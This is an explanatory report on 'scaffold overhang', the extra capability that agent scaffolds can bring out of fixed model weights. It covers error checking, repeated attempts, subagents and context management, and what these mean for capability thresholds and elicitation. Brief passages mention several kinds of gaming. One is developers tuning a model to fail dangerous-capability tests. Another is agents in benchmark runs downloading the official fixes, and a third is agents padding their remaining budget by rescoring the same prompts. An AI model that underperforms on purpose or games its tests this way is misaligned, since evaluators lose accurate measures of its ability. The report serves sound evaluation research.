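# Scaffold overhang: whether capability assessments of AI models must assume future agent scaffolds

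## What a scaffold is and what a capability assessment measures

Scaffold overhang is capability that an AI model does not yet show but that better surrounding software could later bring out. The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. After training, developers can leave a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) unchanged for as long as people use it, while scaffolds keep improving. A company may test a model before release, find that it cannot do some dangerous task, and learn a year later that the same weights can do it inside a newer scaffold.

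### One bug, with and without a scaffold

The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a model alone as answering one prompt and then stopping, with no memory between calls. Suppose a programmer has a project with several failing tests and pastes an error message into such a model. The model can return an explanation or a proposed change to the code. It cannot open the project's files or find out whether the change works, so the programmer has to copy the change in, run the tests and paste the next error back.

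A scaffold automates the copying and pasting between a model and the tools it uses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. Because that request is only text, the scaffold has to run the command, append the result to the prompt and query the model again. It repeats this until an output contains no tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the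 prompt changes as the scaffold adds the errors and the source code to it.

A model together with its scaffold is an agent. Many engineers call everything around the model a "harness", but Hugging Face's glossary uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. The distinction matters little for assessment, where the two usually change together. An "evaluation harness" is the separate software that sets the tasks and grades the results.

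*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with this kind of loop, tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from public Python projects. The model solved 1.31% of them when a search program picked out likely files and the model wrote its fix in one go, and 12.47% when a scaffold let it search, view, edit and run code. On a 300-problem subset, it solved 2.67% in one go, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% in a loop with commands designed for language models, so the loop and the better tools each helped. On the full set, the average solved problem cost $1.59 in computation with the scaffold and $0.13 in one go.

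With later models, running the tests adds less than one might expect. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied only whether the agent could execute code. Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64% of bugs with unlimited execution and 63% with none. Without execution, agents could still search, read and edit over many turns, a loop the paper calls valuable. Part of the problem was misleading feedback, since the agent's own tests had passed in at least 81% of the commercial agents' failures.

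The quality of feedback also seems to explain an uneven result for the newer model GPT-5.6. In *ExecCritic* (2026), adding AI-written tests raised its success rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on another version, SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from privileged tests, which an agent would not normally have, raised the Pro figure to 73.4%. So GPT-5.6 could use good feedback, and a scaffold that supplied better tests would presumably improve its performance.

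### The agent as a pair

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the idea in a form that is useful for assessment. An agent is a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h the scaffold. The scaffold in turn consists of three procedures, h = (C, U, T). Write sₜ for the state of the work at step t: the history so far, the files, any plan, the environment and the remaining budget. Until T signals a stop, the agent repeats three operations:

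- cₜ = C(sₜ). The scaffold builds the context, meaning the text that the model will see.
- aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ). The model produces an output, drawn from its distribution of possible responses to that context.
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x). The scaffold carries out the output as an action on task x, collects the observation oₜ and updates the state.

In the bug example, C puts the error message into the prompt, U runs the test suite, and T ends the run when the model stops calling tools. The model carries out only the middle line. If C leaves a file out of the context, the model has to work without it, however capable it is. If T stops the run early, a nearly finished repair counts as a failure.

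A grader scores the whole run, so the score measures the model and scaffold together rather than the model alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness, or scaffold, H. The paper cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

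An evaluator also cannot find the best scaffold once and use it for everything. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, found that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to another. Developers' own scaffolds did not always get the highest scores from their models. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands on a third, and OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. A failure can therefore come from the model, the scaffold, or a bad match between them, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Fail*.

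### What an assessment is for

A capability assessment is one or more tests that inform a decision about a model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit that promotes common practice in this area, and its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says developers use assessments to look for capabilities they specified beforehand, then use the findings to help decide what to do next.

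Capability thresholds connect an assessment's findings to decisions about a model. A threshold is a level of ability at which a rule or company framework requires safeguards or forbids release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists thresholds first among the common elements of AI companies' safety policies. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a sequence in which the developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, the developer asks whether the model is acceptable to deploy, or to train further, once the safeguards are in place.

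An example protocol that METR published in 2024 shows how developers could base such decisions on a score. Evaluators sort tasks by how long they take a skilled human, from a few minutes to several weeks, and combine the agent's success rates into a single figure in hours. An agent that completes nearly all tasks under fifteen minutes, half of those lasting one to four hours and a tenth of the day-long ones gets a score of 1.7 hours. The developer adjusts that figure for later improvement and compares it with thresholds for holding the weights at all, using the model internally, deploying it, or building a stronger version. METR offered one deliberately cautious threshold, judging that a substantial risk of catastrophe from any of these actions was unlikely if the score was below one hour.

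All of this depends on the score reflecting what the model can do, and successes are more informative about that than failures. If an agent breaks into a test network, the model can do it in at least one scaffold, unless it memorized the solution or the grader was faulty. If the agent fails, the evaluator knows only that this model and scaffold failed together under these conditions, possibly for a trivial reason. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. METR (2024), in guidelines for testing models, gives the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. METR calls such failures "spurious" and advises evaluators to fix them or even count the run as a success.

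A failed test therefore gives a lower bound on ability, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading all such results this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that does not state how the testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Even the lower bound can be too high. METR notes that its own method can overstate ability if evaluators excuse genuine failures.

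Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. It includes prompting, tools, scaffolds, extra computation and fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples. METR gives several reasons in its guidelines for doing this instead of testing the model as it stands. A thief or an employee with access to the weights could modify the model. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to bound what the cleverest of them will achieve. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability, and elicitation makes this harder to do.

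There is no agreed standard for how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

### Two shortfalls

A test result can fall short of a model's eventual ability for two reasons, which discussions of "under-elicitation" often conflate. One is the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test measured and what the best methods available at the time could have elicited. The other is scaffold overhang, the shortfall that would remain even if testers had used every existing method perfectly.

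The pair notation makes the difference exact. Let B(m, e) be the expected score of model m under elicitation method e, where e covers the scaffold along with any prompting, fine-tuning or extra computation. Let E₀ be the set of methods that exist on the test day, e₀ the one the evaluator used, and Eₙ the set after n months in which people have added new scaffolds and nothing else. Then:

- elicitation gap = max B(m, e) over E₀, minus B(m, e₀)
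- scaffold overhang realized by month n = max B(m, e) over Eₙ, minus max B(m, e) over E₀

Neither the elicitation gap nor the overhang can be negative, because e₀ belongs to E₀ and old scaffolds remain available when new ones appear. A hypothetical example shows why the two should be kept separate. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60% and the evaluator's agent scores 40%. Another team could have reached 50% using only what was available that week. Eighteen months later, a new scaffold raises the score to 65% with the same weights. The elicitation gap was 10 points and the overhang was 15. A flawless assessment would have closed the gap and reported 50%, which would still have placed the model below the threshold it later crossed.

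METR's guidelines ask evaluators to sign two separate declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, so another team would be unlikely to do much better on the same test. The second is that any safety margin, the distance between the measured result and the threshold, is large enough to cover projected gains from more elicitation, scale or time. METR suggests checking the first by having a second team try to beat the score, which can be done straight away. Its check for the second has to wait for later measurements, which show whether the projection held.

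The boundary blurs somewhat in practice, because an evaluator with a larger budget might develop a scaffold that would otherwise appear a year later. METR distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, but accepts that some real failures come from the lack of a scaffold that would take a lot of labor to build. One of its 2024 examples is the difficulty of compressing everything an agent needs to remember on a long task into the limited text a model can take in. According to Bolin, Codex now does such compression automatically. A 2024 model might still have failed METR's tests with it, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code's version can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. Still, engineers may already be working to remove a failure that an evaluator correctly classifies as "real" on the day of the test.

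A regulator must decide which agent a capability threshold applies to. A rule could cover the model with the scaffold its developer ships to customers. It could require a test with the best scaffold available at the time, whoever built it. Or it could add an allowance for scaffolds that nobody has built, and so restrict a developer because of a result that no one has observed. The choice matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If a later scaffold raises such a model's capabilities above the threshold, the developer cannot take it back, while a company that serves a model only from its own computers can still retest it, add safeguards or withdraw it.

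## How a scaffold makes a fixed model succeed more often

A model can be good at every step of a long task and still usually fail the task. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A scaffold can raise that figure by making single steps more reliable, catching mistakes before they ruin the result, or retrying the whole task.

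### Catching errors along the way

Suppose a task has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and the scaffold checks every step. The check catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work. Each time it finds an error, the agent gets one more try, which succeeds 90% of the time. The agent then gets a step right with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.981, and all twenty with probability 0.981²⁰, or about 68%, though the model itself is no better. If the check catches only half the errors, the probability of getting all twenty right is 32%.

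Voting can replace the check when nothing in the environment shows whether a step was right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. They split the puzzle into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by k votes. If the correct answer comes up with probability p and has a single wrong competitor, it wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For p = 0.9 and k = 3 that is 99.86%, which would raise the success rate on the twenty-step task from 12% to 97%. Their system, using relatively small models, made over a million moves without an error. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, though, because the steps are known in advance and a program can compare two proposed moves exactly.

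Errors in real agent runs are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs and found that software agents made a mistake 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that some of this difference may arise only because hard tasks produce many errors whatever came before. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the independence formula as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.

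It is less clear whether the formula overestimates or underestimates success on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially harder, but correlation also concentrates the errors in fewer runs. At the two rates that Rahman and colleagues measured, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over a long run. If errors that frequent fell at random, 37% of twenty-step runs would contain none, but with bunching 54% would. An error rate that rises during a run would make long tasks harder, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Part of that fall may itself come from early mistakes carrying over, but either way a scaffold gains most by catching the first mistake.

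A check that catches 90% of errors is plausible mainly where the environment supplies it. After a first mistake, the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed mistakes the agents' own reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents, which got less informative feedback, solved 19% after a first mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The paper presents its recovery figures as directional because the samples are small. The same pattern appeared under four different scaffolds, which suggests that rearranging the agent's loop helps less than giving the agent something reliable to check against.

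### Tools and context management

A well-designed tool can prevent errors as well as carry out the model's requests. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold whose parts they could switch on and off. Its editing tool blocks changes to any file the agent has not yet read, and after each change to a Python file it checks for simple errors such as undefined names.

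Tools fail when they do not match the calls a model tends to make. When Fan and colleagues removed everything except a command line, their smallest model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that no longer existed. These calls ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A large set of tools can also lower a model's success rate. The largest Nemotron model solved 69.4% of SWE-bench Verified with only the command line and 65.8% with the full set of tools, apparently because with the command line it could combine several operations into one command.

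Every tool result makes the prompt longer, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Context management shortens the accumulated history. In the cheapest policy that Fan and colleagues tested, the scaffold first replaces long, old tool outputs with short placeholders. If the history is still too long, the model summarizes the oldest part. The scaffold keeps the task description and the latest turns word for word. With a window of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified without context management overflowed and ended early, and context management raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points across four models. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 percentage points.

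Compression can discard something the agent later needs. Fan and colleagues tried storing the original outputs so that the agent could fetch them back, but most models almost never did, and success rates did not improve. Keeping everything may also hurt performance. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tested an agent that works from screenshots on tasks spanning several applications. It scored 83.2% when the scaffold kept the three latest screenshots, 77.1% with only the latest one and 78.1% with all of them. The one-screenshot and all-screenshot versions each ran only once, on 93 tasks, so the differences amount to five or six tasks.

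### Plans, subagents and stored procedures

For planning, the model writes a short task list and updates it as it works. The scaffold stores the list outside the conversation and puts the current version into every prompt. Nemotron-3 30B solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified with planning and 13.6% without it. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with one. For the two strongest models Fan and colleagues tested, planning cut the cost on this benchmark by about 30% but left success slightly lower. If the model splits the task badly or puts the parts in the wrong order, the mistake carries over into later steps, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that the options for recovery shrink as the run goes on.

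A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It receives a brief and an empty history, works with its own set of tools, and returns a report. The main agent reads this report instead of everything the subagent read. This can fail if the brief leaves out a requirement or the report leaves out something the main agent needs.

Stored procedures, which developers often call skills, are written instructions for recurring jobs such as diagnosing a failed build. The prompt lists only their names and short descriptions, and the agent loads the full text of one when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that, compared with having no procedures, those curated by people raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while those that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

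Models can also write useful procedures themselves. In tests where models answered in a single call, without tools, *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that model-written procedures often beat handwritten ones. *Skill∞* (2026) later reached 60.7% on SkillsBench with automatically written procedures, more than human-curated ones achieved. Its method accepts a revision only when a new run makes progress on the failure that the revision targets, so here too checking against results seems to matter. Stored procedures are an obvious source of scaffold overhang because they are only text, so anyone can write one after a model's release and other people's agents can load it the same day.

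### Repeated attempts and the checker

A scaffold can also have the agent attempt the whole task several times and then submit one of the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For ten attempts at a task with a 10% success rate, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The scaffold reaches that rate only if it always picks a successful attempt when there is one. If it picked at random, its success rate would still be 10%.

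Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the checkers in between. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a correct attempt and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the checker accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the scaffold submits a random accepted attempt, or nothing when there is none, it succeeds with probability

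S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The success rate is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of N attempts, multiplied by the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The chance of an acceptance approaches 1 as N grows, but the share that are correct does not depend on N, so it sets a ceiling on the success rate. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, ten attempts succeed 46% of the time, compared with 65% with a perfect checker. No number of attempts gets past 53%. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong attempts, the ceiling drops to 27%.

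*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that, because software tests miss some bugs, many weaker models could not match a stronger model's single attempt even with unlimited attempts. This limit does not apply to formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts no wrong proofs.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which the simple formula ignores. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With far more attempts, at least one is correct on 98% of the problems, but the share of problems where the most common answer is correct stays near 43%.

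For software agents, too, much of the gain from making several attempts depends on the checker that chooses among them, so a better checker can raise success even when the model and its attempts stay the same. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), with sixteen attempts per task, picking at random solved 22.6% of SWE-bench Verified for one model and 39.6% for another, while a perfect checker would have reached 51.4% and 65.6%. In *SWE-World* (2026), a checker that predicted test results raised an agent's success from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts, but either of two other checkers raised it only to about 59.5%. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in agents' runs. Using it to choose among attempts on Terminal-Bench raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, whereas using Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much larger general model, to choose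 among the same attempts gave 80.9%.

A strict checker can make an agent less successful when the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar found that such a checker lowered one agent's bug-fixing success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent had no alternative to submit.

Some dangerous tasks provide a nearly perfect check on whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an agent that tries to break into a computer will usually find out whether it got in. An attacker who can make many attempts without the failures being noticed may therefore come close to the success rate possible with a perfect checker, and a capability assessment that allows one attempt per task would understate the risk.

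### Adding the parts one at a time

Comparing two finished scaffolds does not show which part made the difference. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a basic scaffold with little more than a command line and added parts to it, calling the result NanoHarness. They tested it on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent can run an existing program and must rebuild it from scratch. They used two models from open-weight families. With the basic scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table gives the change in percentage points.

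| Added to the basic scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and stored procedures brought smaller gains. General-purpose subagents, with roles such as architecture design and test generation, lowered both scores. The subagents that helped had jobs designed for this benchmark. One studied how the original program behaved, one compared the copy's behavior with the original's, and one reviewed the submission. An evaluator who tried only general-purpose subagents would have concluded that delegation does not help these models.

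In one task, an agent had to rebuild jq, a command-line program for processing data. With the basic scaffold, it ran the original program 133 times, mostly to test small details, and its copy passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (25%). With NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 4,425 tests (68%). On another task, rebuilding the calendar program calcurse, the basic agent explored too little, looking at the original only three times before it began writing. With NanoHarness it looked 45 times, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the better scaffold directs exploration instead of simply adding more of it. The full NanoHarness made about twice as many tool calls as the basic scaffold, while the total text sent to the two models grew by only 16% and 7%.

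Tools and task-specific subagents, each added alone, gave Qwen3.7-Max gains that sum to 10.48 points, but the full set of parts gave only 7.37. Some of the parts probably fix the same failures, and compression may have lowered the total. The experiment added parts either one at a time or all at once, so it does not show how NanoHarness would perform with every part except compression. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a part's measured effect holds only for the configuration in which it was tested.

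Hu and colleagues suggest that compression did harm here because rebuilding a program depends on exact requirements and on details that the agent worked out earlier. The agents also stopped sooner, after 62 steps instead of 104 for Qwen3.7-Max and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The setup limits how far the results generalize, because all the component tests used one benchmark and the researchers allowed 300 steps per task instead of ProgramBench's usual 1,000. The lower limit probably penalizes an agent that wastes its early steps. The researchers also found that weaker models often could not make use of a complex scaffold on these tasks. Points on one benchmark also don't convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

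### Getting an agent to keep working

A scaffold can also help an agent use resources it already has. In a 2026 study of optimization tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that another AI model, acting as judge, would score highly. The agent could not see the judge's criteria, but it could submit poems for scoring, up to a fixed limit, and learn from the results. When the limit was high, agents tended to stop long before reaching it.

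Two changes together roughly doubled the final result at every budget. One was adding a few sentences to the prompt. These told the agent that the judge's taste could be learned and that near-perfect scores were possible, and advised it to try very different hypotheses and run controlled comparisons. The agent obtained no more scores than before but learned more from each. At the largest budget, it also generated about 1.3 times as much text.

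The other change was a handoff. Whenever the agent submitted its answer, the scaffold ended the session and started a fresh agent in the same workspace to continue the search, with the saved prompt, the previous agent's summary and all earlier results. The handoff did not change the number of scores allowed, but it used more computation. In tests with 1,000 scores, where agents already used most of the budget, a version of the handoff processed about 2.4 times as many tokens as the improved prompt alone.

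Simply demanding more work did not have this effect. In one version, the scaffold responded to every submission with an instruction to keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of ideas or already had the best solution, with more than half the budget left on average. In another version, the scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its budget, and agents used the rest to rescore the same prompts in large batches.

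Compressing the history frequently also raised scores, though it had lowered them on ProgramBench. This is probably because an agent tuning a prompt needs to remember little beyond its best version and what it has tried, while an agent rebuilding a program needs hundreds of exact details.

Writing poems for a hidden judge is very different from the tasks that worry regulators, and the hint about near-perfect scores gave the agent true information that an ordinary user might not have. But anyone can add such a sentence to a prompt without knowing whether it is true, and with GPT-5.5 in place of Claude, that hint alone raised the normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412.

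## How much the scaffold changes the score, and whether stronger models need it less

Studies that change only a model's scaffold have found effects on its score ranging from no measurable difference to more than 70 percentage points. On bug fixing, the effect mostly shrinks as models improve, but on some harder tasks the strongest models gain the most from a better scaffold, so scaffold overhang may not be a temporary problem.

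### METR's tests of simple scaffolds

In 2024, METR measured how much further work could improve GPT-4's performance, because its example protocol had to allow for later improvement. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering difficult questions with a browser. In METR's most basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's further training of the same model, called post-training, raised this to 30%.

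METR then added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning to the scaffold, and had the agent propose eight actions at every step. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve much on a model that has already had competent training as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It had left out many obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of post-training, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Two more elaborate public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

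By February 2026, companies had put far more work into their own scaffolds, and METR checked whether tests with its simple ones now understated what models could do. It compared time horizons, meaning how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare version of the usual agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where subagents advise, propose several actions and rate them before each step.

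Neither company's scaffold did better than the one METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR also read transcripts of tasks where the companies' scaffolds did much worse and corrected some scoring errors.

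The test does not rule out a moderate gain. METR calls the way it connected both products to its testing system "rough around the edges", and it thought better prompting might help somewhat. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. Even a smaller gain could matter for a model just below a capability threshold.

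Many programmers had a different impression. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the improvement they saw between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It also criticized METR for not testing these products, but a reply pointed out that METR had tested them. Both sides may be right about what they observed, because METR's agents work alone, while Claude Code and Codex mostly serve users who check in on the work. In METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. A scaffold could therefore make a skilled attacker much more productive without improving the score on an autonomous test.

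### A 28-point gap on GAIA

A larger effect appeared in June 2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. The study ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

- a ReAct loop
- a three-role scaffold, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews the progress
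- a two-phase scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points. A software fault ended some runs early, so the last two columns give results on the harder questions with and without those runs.

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
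|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 has the largest gap, answering 84% of the harder questions correctly in the three-role scaffold and 56% in the ReAct loop. This 28-point gap excludes runs in which Anthropic's service kept returning an error code that the testing software could not read. The error mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, but it penalizes the scaffolds for an error they did not cause. Excluding them could overstate the gap, because the error arose when agents fetched web pages, and those questions may have been harder than average. The effect is probably real, since even the 14-point estimate has a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points.

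The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Wang and colleagues' study of medical agents holds the model, tasks, context window and deadline fixed but treats prompts, tool formats and stopping rules as part of the scaffold. That seems right for a capability assessment, since an attacker can change the tools too. But because the tools differed, the 28-point difference does not show that dividing the work into roles helps. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and on the harder questions Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with the two-phase one and 75% with the three-role one. That suggests that structure alone can change the score by about 11 points, at least for Gemini.

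Starace had also planned to let the models use extended reasoning but switched it off to control costs. A model that reasons at length can plan on its own, so a scaffold that imposes a planning step probably helped more here than it would in normal use.

On the harder questions, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in the ReAct loop, 9 in the three-role scaffold and 6 in the two-phase one. But after a failed tool call, agents in the ReAct loop reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% in the three-role scaffold and 51% in the two-phase one. This fits the earlier finding that scaffolds help most by letting agents recover from mistakes, although Starace did not test whether better recovery explains the higher scores.

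### Telling a scaffold effect from chance

Agents rarely get the same score twice, and many comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15 in a customer-service test. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same scaffold moved its score by two.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers only a command line. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

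There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit the output limit. But it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. No scaffold was reliably ahead on the hard tasks when scores were averaged over all seven models.

With 45 tasks, a study like this would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so finding no difference is weak evidence. How researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark can affect the score more than the scaffold itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They also had to discard their own early runs because the agents had internet access and had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts.

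On long tasks, a scaffold may affect how consistently an agent succeeds more than it affects the agent's best result. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, such as improving a model or speeding up a program, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model ran three times per task in several scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average over three runs varied more for some models, with Kimi scoring 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code. An assessment that counts the best of several attempts may therefore depend less on the evaluator's choice of scaffold, although three models are few to generalize from.

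The same researchers also found small examples of scaffold overhang by improving Claude Code. They had Claude Opus 4.8 study how another model, LongCat-2.0, behaved in Claude Code on three tasks and then revise the scaffold's instructions and automatic checks. The revised version told the agent to work out what the grader rewarded, try a larger change when progress stalled, and restore its best result before finishing. After four rounds of revision, LongCat's average score was 0.12 higher on those three tasks and 0.06 higher on other tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 from the same changes. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

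### Scaffold differences next to model differences

Choosing a better model usually matters more than choosing a better scaffold. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected 54 benchmarks to one testing system and ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with all of them, and in its developer's own scaffold. After adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, they estimated a range of 0.451 between the models, 5.2 times the range of 0.087 between the scaffolds.

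That ratio depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes. The eight models ranged from leading ones to the small GPT-5 nano, while all four scaffolds were in serious use. Using entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found nearly equal ranges of 19.4 points between scaffolds with one model and 22.8 points between Claude models with one scaffold.

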